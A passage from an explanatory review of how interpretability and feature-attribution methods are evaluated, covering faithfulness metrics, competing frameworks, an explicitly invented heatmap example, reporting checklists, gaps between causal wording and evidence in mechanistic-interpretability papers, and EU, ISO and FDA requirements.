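- **Causal validity:** the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- **Human interpretability:** people with the explanation predict or repair the model better than people without it.

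Most dimensions come with formulas. If m measures performance on the behaviour and S is the set of components in the explanation, then

necessity = 1 − m(model without S) / m(model)

sufficiency = m(S alone) / m(model)

In the model that outputs the larger of two internal signals, a and b, an explanation that names only a has a necessity of 1 − 3/3 = 0 and a sufficiency of 3/3 = 1 when both signals are 3. Reporting both numbers shows that the model has a backup for a, which a single grade of 0.5 would hide. Barez and colleagues also require a comparison with random sets of components of the same size, since removing many components at once can damage almost any behaviour.

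They admit that their pass marks may be arbitrary. A universal pass mark for specificity would be hard to set because the score depends on the number of controls. They calculate specificity by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If removing a component has the same effect on the target and on each of k controls, specificity is 1/(k + 1), which is 0.5 with one control and 0.1 with nine. A pass mark therefore makes sense only after researchers have fixed the controls.

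| Framework | What determines the order | Does a failure stop the process? | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | closeness to real use | no | two of the three levels |
| Zhou and colleagues | effort | yes, after the low-effort checks | no user tests |
| Sanchez and Yu | strength of evidence | no, judging by their own grades | expert review in Tier 2 |
| Lago and colleagues | a fixed sequence | yes, at each of the first three tests | last |
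| Barez and colleagues | none | no | one of the five dimensions |

### One invented method, stage by stage

An example shows how much the choice of framework matters. The method and all the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

A company has a new heatmap method for a pneumonia classifier. Nobody knows yet that the classifier relies partly on the metal token. The method scores 49 regions of each X-ray. Before testing, the company writes down its claim that, on X-rays from hospitals A and B, blurring the five highest-scoring regions lowers the pneumonia score by at least 0.10 more than blurring five random regions does. It also sets a pass mark for every stage.

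| Stage | Pass mark | Invented result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control: repeat on a network with random weights | heatmaps share at most 1.5 of their top five regions (chance: 0.5) | 0.9 shared | pass |
| Positive control: a network that provably uses a planted mark | mark in the top five for over 80% of images (chance: 10%) | 186 of 200, or 93% (89% to 96%) | pass |
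| Faithfulness at hospitals A and B | extra fall of at least 0.10 | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) | pass |
| Same test at hospital C | extra fall of at least 0.10 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | fail |
| Usefulness: radiologists predict the classifier's answers | at least 5 points better than without heatmaps | 2 points better (−3 to 7) | inconclusive |
| Prospective test: swap tokens in 40 new images | score moves in the predicted direction in clearly more than half | 31 of 40, or 78% (62% to 89%) | pass |

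The idea for the prospective test came from the heatmaps, which often marked the corner with the token. The company predicted that swapping in a token from the hospital with more pneumonia would raise the score, and registered this prediction before an outside laboratory made the swaps. As a control, the laboratory also swapped random patches of the same size, which raised the score in 19 of 40 images, about what chance would produce.

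The failure at hospital C has at least two possible explanations. The method may work badly on those images, or the classifier may draw on so much of each image that no five regions stand out. Either way, the company can't extend its claim to hospital C. The radiologists' result is inconclusive, because the interval includes both no benefit and a benefit larger than the pass mark. The company would need to test more radiologists to find out whether the heatmaps help.

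Suppose the heatmaps also have only an 8% overlap with the areas radiologists outlined, and share an average of 1.2 of their top five regions with Integrated Gradients and LIME. Under the medical-imaging framework, the method would very likely fail on plausibility, and nobody would test its fidelity. Under the genomics workflow, the company might well stop after the first stage because the methods disagree. In either case, the company would not find the token.

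Under TRUST, the method would probably get a profile like GCT's, with a good grade for prospective validation and a weak one for transfer to new settings. The five-dimension scheme would list all the results side by side without an overall verdict. The discovery would still count under both, but a hospital would have to work out which of its decisions the evidence supports.

### What a workable framework needs

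The invented company could interpret its results because it had started with a precise claim. A claim also determines which failures should disqualify a method. A method that gives the same heatmap for a trained network and a random one can't support any claim about what the network learned, so it makes sense to use that test as a gate. A poor match with radiologists' outlines refutes only the claim that the classifier relies on the same regions as radiologists. Even gates that are reasonable individually can reject many sound methods when combined. If five independent gates each wrongly reject a sound method 10% of the time, together they reject it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

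Every stage needs controls, including the expensive ones. Colin and colleagues gave some participants a heatmap that didn't depend on the classifier. Without this control, they couldn't have ruled out that any heatmap simply makes people pay more attention. Laboratory experiments also need to test low-scoring and random targets alongside the promising ones.

Researchers have to choose pass marks before they see the results, and Baer and colleagues show how to do this without forcing every result into a pass or a fail. They preregistered their analysis and decided that a drop of ten percentage points in accuracy would matter. They called a comparison inconclusive when they could neither detect a drop nor rule out one of ten points or more, as for 85% and 100% correctness. None of the frameworks that grade or filter methods includes such a rule.

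The graders should have no stake in the method, and more than one person should grade it. If two people apply the same written criteria separately, how often they agree is a measure of how clear the criteria are. In Baer and colleagues' study, two coders sorted participants' descriptions of the rule into three categories and initially agreed on 173 of 200. Nobody has published an agreement rate for TRUST's grades, and it might be low without definitions of "partial" and "robust".

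Finally, a grade has to state its scope. The plain gradient's results for huskies, leaves and foxes show that a method can be useful on one task and useless on another, so a user learns little from a grade for the method as a whole. A hospital could act on a narrower grade that covers one claim about one model, on one kind of data and for one group of users. The hospital would need a new grade after retraining the classifier, because the new version might rely on something else.

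## What should be reported, and who would check it?

A hospital that receives heatmaps with its classifier can't judge them without knowing how the developers made them. Sarpong and Commey suggest a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution, though it is not an agreed standard. Items 1 to 3 cover the question, items 4 to 7 the method, and items 8 to 10 the evidence. The last column of the table shows a complete report, based on their example of Integrated Gradients on an image classifier, with a few gaps filled in.

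| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | the model, its training data and the number to explain | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; raw score for the predicted class; one image at a time |
| 2. Features and display | what counts as a feature, and any processing before display | single pixels; signed scores, no smoothing |
| 3. Baseline | the reference input | the same image, heavily blurred |
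| 4. Value function or perturbations | what it means for a feature to be absent | the pixel takes its value from the blurred image |
| 5. Path or sampling | the route from the baseline, or the sampling plan | straight line, 200 steps |
| 6. Axioms | which properties the method has and lacks | completeness and linearity; no guarantee of stability |
| 7. Approximation | numerical error, random seeds | error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps; no randomness |
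| 8. Sanity check | the result of randomising the weights or labels | passes weight randomisation |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | at least one measure of each | insertion area 0.74; sensitivity to small image changes 0.18 |
| 10. Known failures | problems likely in this setting | flat gradients on parts of the path; blurred images may be unfamiliar to the network |

Another researcher could recompute the heatmap from these few lines. Sarpong and Commey don't report in their own version whether the scores keep their signs, although item 2 requires it. That choice can determine whether Integrated Gradients passes the check in item 8.

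Their other example, SHAP on a model that predicts loan defaults, doesn't satisfy item 9 because it includes no measure of stability. It reports an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is an average squared error and the model outputs a probability, so the typical error is √0.012 ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Readers can't tell whether that is good without knowing the infidelity of random scores. The checklist doesn't require that comparison, although the genomics guidelines do.

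Authors also choose which measures to report. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that researchers can adjust an evaluation's settings until they get the outcome they want, and item 9 doesn't prevent this. No item covers how authors select their illustrations, so a study could satisfy all ten items and still show only three favorable heatmaps. A study can also comply when its method fails the sanity check, provided the authors report the failure, though Sarpong and Commey add that such a method shouldn't by itself support strong claims about the model's reasoning.

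### When the wording goes further than the test

The checklist covers how authors calculated the scores, but not what they conclude from them. Sarpong and Commey say that some published papers treat a feature's score as the amount the prediction would change if that feature rose by one unit. For the model that outputs the larger of two numbers, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 3 when the input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), but raising x₁ by one unit raises the output by 1.

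Two position papers from 2026 tried to measure how often research on model internals makes claims that its tests don't support. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that "validation is not identification". Validation shows what changed when researchers intervened, while identification is the argument that only the proposed mechanism could have caused the change.

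Suppose engineers silence five units in the pneumonia network and the metal token stops affecting the score. This validates the claim that the units matter. But the units may pass on everything from that corner of the image. To call them a token detector, the engineers must also assume that the units carry only the token's signal, and they should state this assumption so that others can test it.

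Lin and Liu list what common tests leave open:

| Method | Usual evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | the output changes after the patch | the effect may travel along a path the model doesn't normally use |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | behaviour changes when researchers turn up a feature | the features may not be the units the model works with |
| Distributed alignment search | swaps produce the predicted answers | the search may have found a match that doesn't reflect the model's own steps |
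| Probing with ablation | behaviour does or doesn't change after removal | if nothing changes, the information may be spread across other units |

One person coded ten well-known papers, chosen deliberately from several areas of the field, to see whether researchers state such assumptions. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed them partly and four not at all. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim, and three did so in part. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

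Some of Lin and Liu's coding is open to question. They record no falsifiability test for *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies the circuit that completes sentences with the right name. But the paper does test whether the circuit is complete, and the circuit could have failed that test.

The follow-up on 30 papers adds less than it seems to. Two coders again found no dedicated section in any paper, but they had only the titles, abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract has no room for such a section, so this result was almost inevitable. The coders also often disagreed about how much a paper disclosed. They gave the same code to 57% of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where

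kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would therefore have produced about 42% agreement. Under a strict rule, 19 papers counted as using a validation score in place of an assumption, and 26 did under a looser rule.

Lin and Liu's remedy comes from economics, where authors who claim that one thing causes another normally state the assumptions behind the claim. They want authors to do five things:

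1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test each core assumption, or say what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

For the five units, the engineers could state that their claim is causal, rests on ablation, and assumes the units carry only the token's signal. They could then move other objects into the same corner and check whether silencing the units also removes those objects' influence. If it does, the engineers can claim only that the units carry information from the corner. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests.

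### Counting the gap

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. They used a ladder with three rungs:

- **Association:** does A go together with B?
- **Intervention:** does changing A change B?
- **Counterfactual:** for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?

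They also put claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique on the top rung. Each claim received one rung for its method and one for its wording, and

gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

A probe that reads a concept from a network's activity is on the first rung, but saying that the network "encodes" the concept is a third-rung claim, so the gap is 2. Patching is on the second rung, and calling its result "the circuit" is also a third-rung claim, so the gap is 1.

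Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap, and 12.4% had a gap of 2. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the gaps. Papers on finding circuits had a higher average rate (64%) than applied papers (35%).

The exact rate is uncertain because language models scored the claims. When seven models repeated the scoring, they all agreed on the rung of the wording for only 34.4% of claims. Joshi and colleagues give a range of 47% to 54%, depending on how they treat conventional phrases such as "the circuit". But when they reran Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the main result, with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in only 41.9%, below that range.

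The scoring also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the information, and under that definition the gap disappears. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One paper they used to calibrate the scoring had strong wording, but several groups had replicated its results.

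Both studies support the modest conclusion that readers can easily take many claims to mean more than the tests established. Authors could fix much of this by rewording. For example, a probe can support the claim that "a probe can read the hospital from layer 5", but the claim that "the network uses the hospital" needs an intervention.

### Three standards for a claim

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability to become a way of evaluating models, and argue that its claims must first meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism again across runs and on somewhat different inputs. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do in untested conditions.

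Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor". Suppose one neuron causes the masculine wording, and every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit the data and would reproduce on similar data. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish them, because the neuron should activate only if it responds to men. An engineer needs that result before deciding whether the neuron is a fault to repair.

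Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the standards. One of the four is concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts named by experts, such as a narrowed joint, and then base their answer on them.

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
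| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

No family meets all three. The "no" for sparse autoencoders has some support from a study that Lee and colleagues cite, in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat data, didn't carry over when the model read ordinary web text. The reasons for some other ratings are less clear, and Lee and colleagues don't define the boundary between "maybe" and "yes".

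Rating whole families of methods is also awkward because falsifiability is a property of individual claims. The claim that attention shows which words the model relies on is falsifiable, since the test with planted articles in beer reviews produced strong evidence against it. A vague interpretation of a heatmap would be hard to refute, whichever method produced the heatmap. The standards are therefore more useful for judging a particular claim than for choosing a method.

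### Review after publication

Someone still has to check what authors report, and ordinary peer review can miss problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about how small trained networks perform group operations, such as combining two shuffles of five cards into a single shuffle. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) brought the two accounts into one framework. Lan and colleagues conclude that both earlier studies were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly.

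They propose continuous review on a public platform, alongside peer review. Researchers could post replications, failed attempts and small corrections that would never appear in a paper, and others could comment at any time. Much of this work already exists but is hard to find. For example, one researcher applied a stricter test to the name-completion circuit, recovered only fractions of the original effect, and reported this in a comment under a blog post.

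The platform would also record what each claim depends on and warn the claim's followers if one of those assumptions later proved false. Experts and other users would debate guidelines on public pages and revise them as evidence came in.

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with a model that looks for signs of a heart attack in short patient descriptions. In their example, researchers have used patching to claim that certain components do the reasoning. The auditors would first obtain the exact model, code and test data. They would read the altered descriptions to check that the new symptoms were realistic, confirm that the changes made the model miss urgent cases, and then repeat the patching. This takes far more work than completing a ten-item checklist, but it can reveal that a reported number came from a badly designed test.

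They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they want guidelines to be only one part of an evaluation. The DNA study supports this warning. Zhou and colleagues reported several measures across thousands of sequences but not the chance level for finding a binding site, which Han and Kim later supplied in a reanalysis.

Neither case shows that the platform is necessary. Wu and colleagues' study and Han and Kim's reanalysis were ordinary papers, and Wu and colleagues published theirs in the same year as the second of the studies it reconciled. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have the active users the platform would depend on. They hope that public portfolios of reviews and replications would reward people for the work, but they haven't tested this.

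### What laws and formal standards require

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent binding law on the subject. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. It also requires providers to give clear and correct instructions, including information that helps explain the output where applicable. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

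Neither article sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A regulator might argue that a misleading heatmap isn't correct information, but would have to choose a way to prove that it misleads. Seth and Sankarapu argue that the lack of standard metrics will make it hard for companies to show they comply. For most high-risk systems that aren't part of a regulated product, the provider assesses its own compliance, so a system may go on sale without any outsider having checked its explanations.

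Article 13 doesn't apply yet. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The law moved the start of the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards first. Those standards could still include a test of explanations.

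In September 2025, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification that describes explainability methods and gives guidance on choosing them (ISO/IEC, 2025). The draft of the specification defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, which makes sense only if the reasons are the real ones. An annex to the draft warns about confirmation bias and overly persuasive explanations.

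The published ISO/IEC specification covers testing in a clause called "Evaluation of the explainability component", which takes up about two of its more than 60 pages, according to the contents list. But the specification is voluntary, so a company can sell a system without following it unless a law or contract requires it.

Medical-device regulators also pay more attention to whether people can use a model's output than to whether an explanation is true of the model. Lan and colleagues cite guiding principles that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published in 2021. One principle is that developers should consider how well people can interpret the output, with an emphasis on how the person and the AI perform together. A heatmap could improve that joint performance without being faithful to the model, for instance by reminding a radiologist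 to look at the lower lungs.

The FDA also issued draft guidance in 2025 on what companies should submit for devices that use AI, but FDA guidance is not binding. The framework by Lago and colleagues, who work at the FDA, does include a fidelity test, but the framework is a research proposal and doesn't oblige manufacturers to run the test.
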